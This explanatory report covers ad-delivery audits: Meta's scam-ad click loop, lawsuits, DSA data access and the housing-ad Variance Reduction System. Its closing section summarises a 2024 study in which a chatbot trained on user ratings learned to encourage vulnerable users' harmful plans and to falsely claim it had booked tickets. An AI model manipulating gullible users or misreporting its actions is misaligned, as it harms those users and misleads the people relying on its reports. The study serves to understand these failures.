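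Almost two-thirds of the ads captured from one man who was trying to gamble less were for gambling, and he often saw 15 or more in a row. *Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians most at risk*, from the Australian health charity FARE, also reports that Facebook had assigned the ten people studied 89 interests related to alcohol and gambling, and that 201 alcohol companies and 63 gambling companies had shared data about them with Facebook.

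A breakdown by age and sex would miss this kind of harm. The harm is not clearly emergent, though, because a gambling company that uploads its customer list is choosing to reach people who gamble, even if it doesn't know which of them are trying to stop. Facebook's interest labels and delivery may have added to the effect, but we can't tell how much from ten people with no comparison group.

Newer panels are larger or include people whom earlier ones missed. *Unhealthy Digital Marketing Among Aboriginal People in Australia* reports on a pilot, #DigitalMob, that used recordings of participants' time online to estimate how much marketing they saw. The median was 40 pieces of unhealthy branded content a day, and gambling made up over a quarter of all detections. The pilot had no matched group of other Australians, so it could measure exposure but not skew.

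During the 2025 Australian election, MOAT collected more than 22,000 ads from voters' phones. QUT (2026), the university that led the work, reports that these included scams and impersonation as well as political advertising. In October 2025, the ADM+S Centre's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025) invited people aged 16 to 24 to join a panel covering Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

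### Facebook's ban on the NYU researchers

Ali and colleagues adapted their extension from Ad Observer, which New York University researchers had built to collect political ads and their targeting explanations from thousands of volunteers. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled those researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the Ad Library's data tools.

Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and gathered information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. It also cited the privacy programme it had to run under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

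Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who led the project, replied that the extension collected ads, not volunteers' private posts or details of their friends. The people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names appear on the ads they pay to publish. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported this account. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

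The letter refuted the claim that the order required a ban, but Facebook could still enforce its own terms. Ali and colleagues started collecting data three months later, acknowledging that platforms reserve the right to ban users who scrape. They argued that the public benefit outweighed any risk to Facebook, and that breaking its terms in this way did not violate American computer crime law. Castleman and Korolova had participants share their ads themselves instead of collecting them automatically, which partly explains why they had so few ads per person.

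Donated ads carry a privacy risk, mainly for the volunteers who donate them. When Chen and colleagues gave a language model only descriptions of the ads each person had seen, it identified the person's gender 75% of the time and missed their age by less than one bracket on average. A collection of ads can therefore reveal a good deal about its donors even after researchers have removed their names.

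## What company records add to outside audits

In Ali and colleagues' panel, 36 people received 80% of the deceptive ads, but the donated data could not show why. Internal Meta documents described by Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025) suggest one reason. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system is meant to match ads to people's interests.

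### Meta's estimates of its scam ads

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That total includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Meta used a narrower category, "higher risk" scam ads, for those that show clear signs of fraud. It estimated that it showed 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That was an average of four or five ads a day for each of its more than 3 billion daily users.

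Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and the company bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suppose the software correctly estimates that each of 100 advertisers is 90% likely to be a fraudster. About 90 of them are fraudsters, but all 100 can keep advertising because a ban would also remove about ten honest businesses. In 2024, Meta began charging suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an auction, a measure it calls "penalty bids".

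### From one click to more scam ads

The loop needs only the ordinary ad auction:

1. A scammer buys an ad that promises high returns and asks Meta for clicks.
2. Somebody clicks on it, perhaps out of hope, curiosity or confusion.
3. Meta's models treat the click as a sign of interest and raise the estimated action rate for that person and similar ads.
4. Those ads, including ones from other scammers, now have a higher total value in that person's auctions and win more often.
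5. The person sees more scam ads and has more chances to click, which gives the models further evidence of interest.

In the earlier example with rival ads worth 0.5 to 2.5 cents per view, doubling an ad's predicted click rate from 1% to 2% raised the share of auctions it won from 25% to 75%. If one click on a scam ad doubles that person's predicted click rate in this way, the ad reaches them three times as often.

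Penalty bids leave this loop in place. If the penalty halves the scam ad's value in every auction, the ad wins none of the auctions for a person who has not clicked and 25% of those for a person who has. Their combined scam views fall by three-quarters, but all the remaining views go to the person who clicked. The real effect depends on rival bids and on how Meta applies the penalty, but a measure that reduces fraud overall can still concentrate the rest on the people most likely to fall for it.

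This is the clearest documented case of predatory targeting without anyone telling the system to look for gullible people, because the company's own documents give the cause. The system shows people ads similar to those they have clicked on. The same rule shows ads for running shoes to someone who clicked on running shoes, and it does harm only because of what some ads sell.

The size of the effect is unknown. Horwitz describes the loop in one sentence and doesn't say how many more scam ads a person sees after clicking. Scammers may also add to the effect by targeting people who responded before.

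Horwitz found a related effect when he bought ads to test Meta's checks. His ads asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's Advantage+ software offered ten alternatives, one of which asked, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He had not asked for a pitch to people short of money. Meta suggested that he approve all ten and let its system move his budget to whichever performed best. He declined, and his original ads reached more than 20,000 users.

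### What managers knew and decided

People at Meta decided how much fraud could enter the loop that the optimizer produced. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

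The best evidence that Meta could have done more about banned ads comes from its business with Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from those advertisers. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

Managers also learned of a side effect after Taiwan made Meta verify the identity of all advertisers. Scam ads fell there, but many of the blocked advertisers had also chosen to advertise in other countries, and Meta's system showed their ads more often in those countries. Staff wrote that the harm would move along with the revenue. No one had programmed the system to send scams abroad, but once staff had measured the effect, Meta could no longer call it unforeseen. The company considered verifying advertisers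 worldwide, at an estimated cost of $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, but dropped the plan.

There is less evidence about what managers decided to do about the click loop. Someone at Meta knew about it, but Horwitz does not report that anyone chose to keep it. Since Meta already scores advertisers for fraud, it could presumably stop counting clicks on suspected scams as signs of interest. A record of Meta rejecting such a proposal would show that it had accepted the harm as well as caused it.

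Stone said the documents "present a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta said the true share was below 10% but did not give it. Stone also disputed that 0.15% was a hard limit. He said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. The reported drop in revenue counts against the idea that Meta introduced the bids to profit from fraud.

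According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Platformer questions how much that drop means, given that Meta was failing to act on so many valid reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which may have discouraged some users from reporting.

### Lawsuits and the European Commission

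Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on May 11, 2026. It alleges, among other things, that Meta's algorithms steer deceptive ads towards people who have clicked on scam ads before, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the county's law firms. The county wants a court order to stop the practice, civil penalties, and repayment of people's losses.

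On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office attributes to Reuters a finding that Meta knows which consumers are most vulnerable and uses this knowledge to help advertisers reach them. Horwitz's Reuters article described only a system that matches ads to interests, while the state's version implies that Meta set out to exploit vulnerable people.

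Private suits have been less successful. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit by investors who had lost money to schemes advertised on Facebook, because federal securities law barred their state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Two similar suits, over losses of nearly $30 million, failed on the same ground, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. These dismissals did not resolve whether Meta's system steers scams towards particular people.

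Other cases concern what Meta owes its users. Facebook users who lost money to fake ads have taken their claim to a federal appeals court. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in April 2026 and argues that Section 230 does not protect the company from its claims, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

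On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had breached the DSA by neither properly assessing the risk of scam ads nor taking effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The findings concern fake accounts, weak reporting tools and similar failures, and do not mention the click loop. Meta can still reply. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. One of the internal documents contains a forecast of penalties of up to $1 billion.

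### Two versions of an ad, measured from inside

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used Meta's records to survey real advertisers' campaigns, which an audit using paired ads can't do. Three of the five authors are Meta employees who own shares in the company. A fourth, Gordon Burtch, is a professor at Boston University who works for Meta one day a week.

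The researchers studied A/B tests, in which an advertiser uses Meta's tools to compare versions of a campaign. Meta randomly assigns each user to one version, and the auction then determines which of those users see it. The researchers call it divergent delivery when the two versions reach different kinds of people. This can mislead an advertiser, since one picture may get more clicks just because it was shown to people who were more interested.

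The sample contained 181,890 tests from the spring of 2025. The researchers compared the viewers of each version on 86 features. Fourteen were facts such as age group, sex, language and type of phone. The other 72 came from Meta's user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a person's behaviour and helps the system rank ads. To put all the features on one scale, they calculated:

**standardized difference = (average for version A − average for version B) / standard deviation**

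They treated a value above 0.2 in either direction as meaningful. For sex, 0.2 is roughly the gap between an audience that is 55% female and one that is 45% female.

About 22% of all feature comparisons, not 22% of tests, showed a difference above 0.2. Chance inflates this figure because a test could enter the sample with only 30 recorded impressions per version, and at that size luck alone would push about 44% of differences past 0.2. Significance tests are better evidence because they account for sample size. They found 25% of the differences significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce 5%.

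Some of the divergence arose because many advertisers gave the two versions different goals, audiences or budgets. The researchers therefore narrowed the sample, first to tests whose versions shared a goal and then to those that also shared an audience, budget and bidding method. The table shows the percentage of differences above 0.2.

| Advertiser's goal | Same goal | Same goal, audience, budget and bidding |
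|---|---|---|
| Awareness (being seen widely) | 12% | 5% |
| Conversions, such as sales | 17% | 14% |
| Leads, such as sign-ups | 22% | 23% |
| Engagement, such as likes | 24% | 28% |
| Traffic to a website | 26% | 29% |

Tests with matched settings had much less divergence only in awareness campaigns, where the system has the least need to find people who will respond. For three of the other goals, tests with matched settings had slightly more divergence. The columns contain different advertisers' tests, so they don't show what would happen if one advertiser changed its settings.

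Burtch and colleagues then kept only awareness tests in which each version was a single still image and people saw it about once. That left three tests, and none of their differences exceeded 0.2. In 17 older tests with the same settings, about 3% of the differences did. One of the authors also helped run a test with five ads, which was set to reach as many people as possible, limited to one view per person per week, and shown only in Facebook's news feed. It showed no significant imbalance.

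### What the study adds to paired ads

These records show that divergence is widespread in ordinary campaigns, even when the two versions of an ad have the same target audience and budget. The skew that auditors found therefore did not appear only because they wrote unusual ads. Burtch and colleagues call the divergence intentional, because an A/B test is supposed to show how each version would perform in normal use. The resulting skew can still be emergent, because it can arise without Meta intending to exclude any particular group.

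Ad delivery can still skew under the settings that reduced divergence. Ali and colleagues ran ads with transparent pictures under matched settings and asked Facebook only for reach, yet the standardized difference in the share of men was still about 0.3. Advertisers testing two pictures for one product may choose pictures that are much more alike than the ones in that study. Facebook may also have changed its system since 2019.

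The study gives auditors a new reason to distrust an audience that looks balanced. In traffic campaigns with matched settings, 16% of the differences in the fourteen ordinary features exceeded 0.2, as did 31% of those in the embedding. Outsiders see only age, sex and location, so they can miss much of the sorting. Burtch and colleagues suggest a stricter check for comparable audiences, accepting a test only if no difference in age or sex has a t-statistic above 1.5 (the t-statistic is much like the Z used in paired-ad audits). They warn that even this does not guarantee balance on the features outsiders can't see.

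The features did not include race, and the researchers did not sort the ads by subject. The study therefore can't show whether job ads diverge by sex more than shoe ads do, or whether any of the divergence caused harm.

### Ad archives under the DSA

Reuters relied on leaked documents, and Burtch and colleagues relied on Meta's cooperation. The DSA gives outsiders a legal right to some records. Article 39 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads, and to leave each ad there for a year after it was last shown. Each entry must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting choices and the total number of people reached.

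Meta's archive also breaks down an EU ad's reach by age and sex. An auditor can therefore search it, without buying any ads, for real job ads that were open to everyone but went mostly to men. However, the archive can't provide the controls that make paired ads convincing. It doesn't show the advertiser's bid or the competing ads, and a real employer rarely runs a matched ad at the same time.

Ad archives are weakest on scams. When a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, Article 39 requires it to replace the ad's content and the advertiser's name in the archive with the reason for removal. Researchers can therefore read in full only the scams that the platform has not caught.

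A platform can also remove harmful ads from the results of archive searches it expects outsiders to run. Horwitz reports that Meta did this in Japan, where regulators were using the Ad Library to judge how well Meta was tackling scams. Staff identified the most popular search terms for finding fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the suspected scams that came up. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Eventually, they went days without finding one. Meta then used the method in other markets, including Europe and the United States.

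Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. Removing them helps users, but it makes the search an unreliable measure of how common scams are. If Meta removes scams that contain the phrase "guaranteed profit" and misses those worded differently, a regulator who searches for that phrase will find nothing and may conclude that scams are rare. Data donated by volunteers is a useful check because their feeds do not depend on anyone's search terms.

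The Commission has enforced the archive rules. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because X's archive left out basic facts such as an ad's content and who had paid for it. It also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its archive by showing advertisers' targeting choices and giving figures on viewers by age group and gender.

### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from the same large platforms. One covers data already public on the service, such as posts and view counts, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. The other covers internal data and requires official approval. It opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

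A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, which for Meta is Ireland, makes the final decision. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it lacks the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative.

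The rules list examples of what researchers can request, including individual histories of what people saw and clicked on, data on ad targeting and prices, and A/B test results. Auditors of ad delivery have lacked all of these.

Platforms have resisted giving researchers access even to public data. X was fined partly because its terms barred researchers from collecting this data themselves. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applying for public data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data.

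With approved access to individual histories, auditors could study the scam loop much more closely by counting the scam ads each person saw before and after first clicking on one. A rise would be consistent with the loop, but it could have other causes. Someone who has just started looking for investments may click on a scam and also attract more investment ads through searches and visits to other websites. To separate these effects, Meta would have to ignore scam clicks when choosing ads for a random group of users and see whether that group then received fewer scam ads than other users. Researchers cannot require Meta to run this experiment under Article 40, which only entitles them to data.

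The law also does not help with American questions, such as whether Black users see more ads for poor-value colleges, because the research must concern risks in the EU. In the United States, outsiders have had narrower official records, such as the compliance reports Meta filed under a legal settlement. Even in Europe, platforms generally do not record users' race, so an auditor with full access to the delivery logs would still have to estimate it.

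Delivery logs also can't show what managers knew about a harm or why they didn't act on it. That evidence is in memos and messages like those Reuters obtained. Santa Clara County's lawyers may be able to demand more of these documents if their case goes ahead.

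## Testing a repair: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta changed the way it delivers housing ads in 2023 to settle a discrimination case. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had filed a complaint in August 2018, and the Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other traits protected by the Fair Housing Act when they chose who saw housing ads. This was the Justice Department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under that law, according to its *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

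### The 2022 settlement

A federal court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest available according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) mainly required Meta to build a system that would bring the people who saw a housing ad closer in sex and estimated race to the people eligible to see it. If Meta and the department had failed to agree on targets, the whole settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022.

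Under the 2022 settlement, Meta also stopped using Special Ad Audience, an earlier attempt at repair, for housing ads. The tool finds users similar to an advertiser's customers, and Meta had altered and renamed it after its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues then audited the new version from outside and found that demographic bias persisted, as Imana and colleagues recount.

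### How VRS adjusts an ad

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) works while an ad is running:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing. Meta also looks for housing ads that advertisers have not declared.
2. Meta works out the make-up of the eligible audience, usually from a sample of about 6,000 people. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads of any kind they saw in the last 30 days.
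3. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta measures what share of its impressions went to each group.
4. VRS compares the two sets of shares and raises or lowers the ad's bid in later auctions.
5. It measures the audience again and repeats the adjustment.

Because of the weighting in the second step, somebody who saw 300 ads last month counts three times as much as somebody who saw 100. A group that spends less time on Facebook therefore has a smaller share of the baseline than it would if everyone counted equally.

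The gap between the eligible and delivered shares is called the variance:

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|**

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, as an excess in one group and a shortfall in the other. For race, Meta uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

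Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, but it uses both only to measure the audience as a whole. The model that adjusts bids gets the latest variance and the viewer's embedding, Meta's numerical summary of their behaviour. It uses these to predict whether a higher or lower bid for that viewer would reduce the variance. This can work only if people's behaviour correlates with their sex and race.

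Meta (2023) says it built VRS because of that link between behaviour and demographics. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company extended VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and planned to launch it for housing and job ads in Canada that month. The settlement required neither extension.

### The targets and the official reviewer

The two sides agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance no higher than 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the share of larger ads that had to have a variance no higher than 10% for sex increased from 82.6% in April to 91.7% in December, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023).

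An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. The table compares the final targets with the results Guidehouse reported for May to August 2024 in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
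|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse couldn't get data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test Meta's sampling and its method of estimating race. This was a useful check on the calculation, but it could have missed an error in Meta's original counts.

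The targets are also levels of coverage, so an ad that would have had a balanced audience without VRS counts towards them just as much as one that VRS corrected. Finding out what VRS changes requires comparing ads with and without it.

### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues made that comparison by running two copies of the same ad and declaring only one as a housing ad, which turns VRS on for that copy. They adapted this from the paired-ad design, in which earlier auditors had changed the ad and kept the delivery system the same.

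The researchers couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and Meta accepted the housing label on them. The hair product and golf ads were likely to produce skewed audiences, which would give VRS something to correct.

Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and with clicks as its objective. It targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Testing the six ads separately for sex and race on three sets of audiences produced 36 pairs.

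The two copies in each pair went to different random samples of voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other. This loses one advantage of ordinary paired ads, because other advertisers may have competed harder for one sample than the other. Random sampling makes it unlikely that such differences would favor the same copy in most of the 36 pairs.

The researchers didn't know Meta's baseline for these audiences, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. On its own, this would be somewhat circular, because it judges the VRS ads by their own average. But Meta's estimates of how many voters on each list it had matched to accounts gave almost the same shares (43% Black and 45% male), which makes the baseline credible.

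For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS. VRS brought it below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs, so VRS had little to reduce.

The result for race is strong evidence that VRS does what the settlement required. It doesn't depend on Meta's race estimates, because the researchers used voter records and the viewers' region to identify race, as earlier auditors had. To save money, they didn't repeat the tests with the regions swapped, so some of the original skew could reflect place as well as race.

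### Fewer people for the same money

VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad. Across the 36 pairs, mean reach was 9.82% lower with VRS, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher on average. With a fixed budget, these are nearly the same result. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

Some of the extra cost may come from other effects of the housing label. For example, Meta also removes features based on protected traits, which may make its models worse at finding viewers who are cheap to reach. The study's design can't separate that effect from the effect of the bid adjustments.

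Declaring an ad as housing may affect its delivery in ways other than turning on VRS at full strength, and the hair product ad gives some idea of how much. Its audience was 60–65% Black when the researchers declared no category and 43–44% Black when they declared it as housing. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55–60% Black, although Meta says VRS covers those categories too. Any changes shared by all three categories can therefore explain only a small part of the correction for housing.

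The same test raises doubts about Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads. The variance of the job and credit versions stayed above 10%, the limit that most housing ads have to meet. But the test used only one ad, run on three audiences, and even the housing targets allow 19% of larger ads to exceed 10% for race. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job and credit ads, and without published targets for those ads, outsiders can't tell whether this one was an exception.

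### Equal because everybody gets less

A company can reduce variance by showing an ad to more people in the group that was missing out, or to fewer people in the other group. The second method is called leveling down. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta could meet the settlement's targets by leveling down.

In the earlier example, an ad is worth 2 cents per view for men and 1 cent for women, and rival ads are worth anything from 0 to 3 cents. The ad wins two-thirds of the auctions for men and one-third of those for women. Doubling the bid for women would let it win two-thirds of both, if the budget allowed. Halving the bid for men would let it win one-third of both. Either change would bring the variance to zero when equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but the second would halve men's views without increasing women's.

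Imana and colleagues found leveling down in practice. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a similar number. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, but the correction didn't change their conclusion.

A smaller audience for a hair product does no great harm. But if VRS also shrinks the audience for real housing ads, some people will miss a flat they would otherwise have heard about, and the ad may not reach anyone from the under-served group in their place.

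### What the targets leave out

The settlement measures impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half the impressions go to each sex. Against a 50/50 baseline, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead.

Coverage also gives equal weight to every ad that passes the minimum number of impressions, whether it was shown a thousand times or a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets on small ads and leave many of the largest ones skewed.

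To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The target of 81% coverage for race lets 19% of larger ads exceed a variance of 10%. If those were the largest 19% of the political ads, 78.9% of all impressions would fall outside the limit, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. This assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. The researchers found no evidence that Meta had exempted large ads on purpose, and they suggest setting separate targets for large and small ads to rule it out.

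VRS also measures sex and race separately, so it can miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Half the viewers are Black and half are women, so both variances are zero, yet no Black woman has seen the ad. The lawsuit also covered religion, disability, national origin and family status, none of which VRS measures directly.

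Meta assigns people to a racial group when BISG gives a probability of at least 50%, and the resulting errors tend to make skew look smaller than it is. Guidehouse found that coverage changed with the cut-off but considered 50% reasonable because it is standard practice. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. Imana and colleagues object that Meta doesn't publish how much noise it adds, which makes it hard to tell whether a mismatch between an outside test and Meta's figures comes from noise or a fault.

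Guidehouse's findings about VRS are compatible with those of Imana and colleagues. Guidehouse checked the number the two sides had agreed on, and it met its target. But the agreement set no target for reach or price, and Guidehouse received no information on costs. A company that has to meet one target has reason to meet it in whatever way suits it best, so somebody outside the agreement needs to test what the target omits. In this case the missing information was cheap to get, with ad budgets totaling $1,440 for 36 pairs of ads at $20 per ad.

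### Splitting the budget between groups

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of one $20 ad that used VRS. In the vast majority of another 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

This shows that Meta could probably have reduced skew while losing fewer viewers than VRS did. The comparison was with VRS, not ordinary delivery, so splitting may still lose some viewers. Equal spending also doesn't guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach.

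Most advertisers of homes and jobs couldn't split a budget this way because they don't know their audience's race and Meta bars them from selecting people by sex. Meta would have to split it for them. It already estimates race for VRS and has tools that divide advertisers' budgets automatically.

### A state agency tries it on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign with the state agency whose Google Search ads offered help to small businesses. The agency had run two versions of the campaign for 31 weeks in 2024, one set to get as many clicks as possible and the other to get conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

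Only the clicks campaign was consistently skewed. Among impressions that Google could assign to a sex, men received 55.0% in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. Men were more likely to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to convert, so an advertiser's choice of goal may be enough to change who sees its ad. The researchers couldn't confirm this explanation.

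The split was harder to arrange than on Meta because Google labels many users' gender as unknown. An advertiser can target men, women, or either group plus unknown users, but not unknown users alone. Separate campaigns for men and women would therefore have excluded everyone whose gender Google couldn't label, a group likely to include more poor people.

Corpus and Koenecke ran separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. For six weeks in early 2025, they alternated between including users of unknown gender in the men's campaign and including them in the women's. The table shows men's share of impressions among users of known gender.

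| Who each campaign targeted | Clicks campaign | Conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody (original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke describe including unknown users as a useful middle ground. For the clicks campaign, the evidence doesn't show much benefit. The drop from 55.0% to 54.7% is tiny, and the 99% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 53.3% to 56.1%. At the original campaign's scale, the drop would mean about 400 more women seeing the ad. Targeting one sex at a time would add more than 4,000 women but exclude unknown users. The measure of skew also leaves those users out, so it would not reflect their exclusion.

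In the conversions campaign, targeting one sex at a time changed a slight skew towards women into a larger skew towards men. Including unknown users brought the audience close to an even split.

Equal budgets didn't produce equal audiences because the prices differed. In the clicks campaigns that each targeted one sex, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, so showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. At those prices, the agency would have had to spend about 52% of its money on women to reach both sexes equally. Prices change, so Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the split as a campaign runs.

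Splitting also raised the overall cost. The agency paid the least per thousand impressions when it targeted everyone, more when it targeted one sex plus unknown users, and the most when it targeted one sex alone. This is compatible with the results on Meta, where splitting was cheaper than VRS. However, the original campaigns ran from April to November and the split ones ran in January and February, so some of the changes in cost and skew may be seasonal.

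### After the settlement's term

The settlement's term ran until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, send reports to Guidehouse or answer to the court for its delivery of housing ads, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. In June 2026, Meta still required advertisers to apply the labels that turn it on, which declare that an ad is for housing, jobs or financial products (a category that replaced credit in the United States in January 2025). Meta's help page on these categories was still online in early September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such pages. But the labels also restrict how advertisers can target people, so Meta could have kept them for that and switched VRS off.

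An advertiser can test this without Meta's help by running the hair product ad again, once with the housing label and once without. If the labelled copy's audience is much closer to the eligible audience than the unlabelled copy's is, Meta is probably still correcting delivery. If both copies have the same skew, it has probably stopped.

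## The same designs applied to chatbots and AI agents

Meta's ad system learns from clicks which people to show an ad. Developers can train a chatbot in much the same way, using its users' ratings, the time they spend with it or their purchases. If a few people reward replies that are bad for them, the model can raise its score by giving those people such replies and treating everybody else well. People's messages often show which of them are vulnerable, so the model can do this without a list.

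### A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and mostly behaved well. They then trained it in rounds:

1. The chatbot replies to many simulated users, each with a written background and a request.
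2. A second language model plays those users and rates the replies.
3. Training makes the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely.
4. The new version of the chatbot goes through the same steps, until its ratings stop rising.

The conversations covered therapy-style talk, ticket booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics. At first, the researchers made every simulated user "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket or to talk them out of the trip.

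Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Gameable users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds didn't describe gameable users as gullible.

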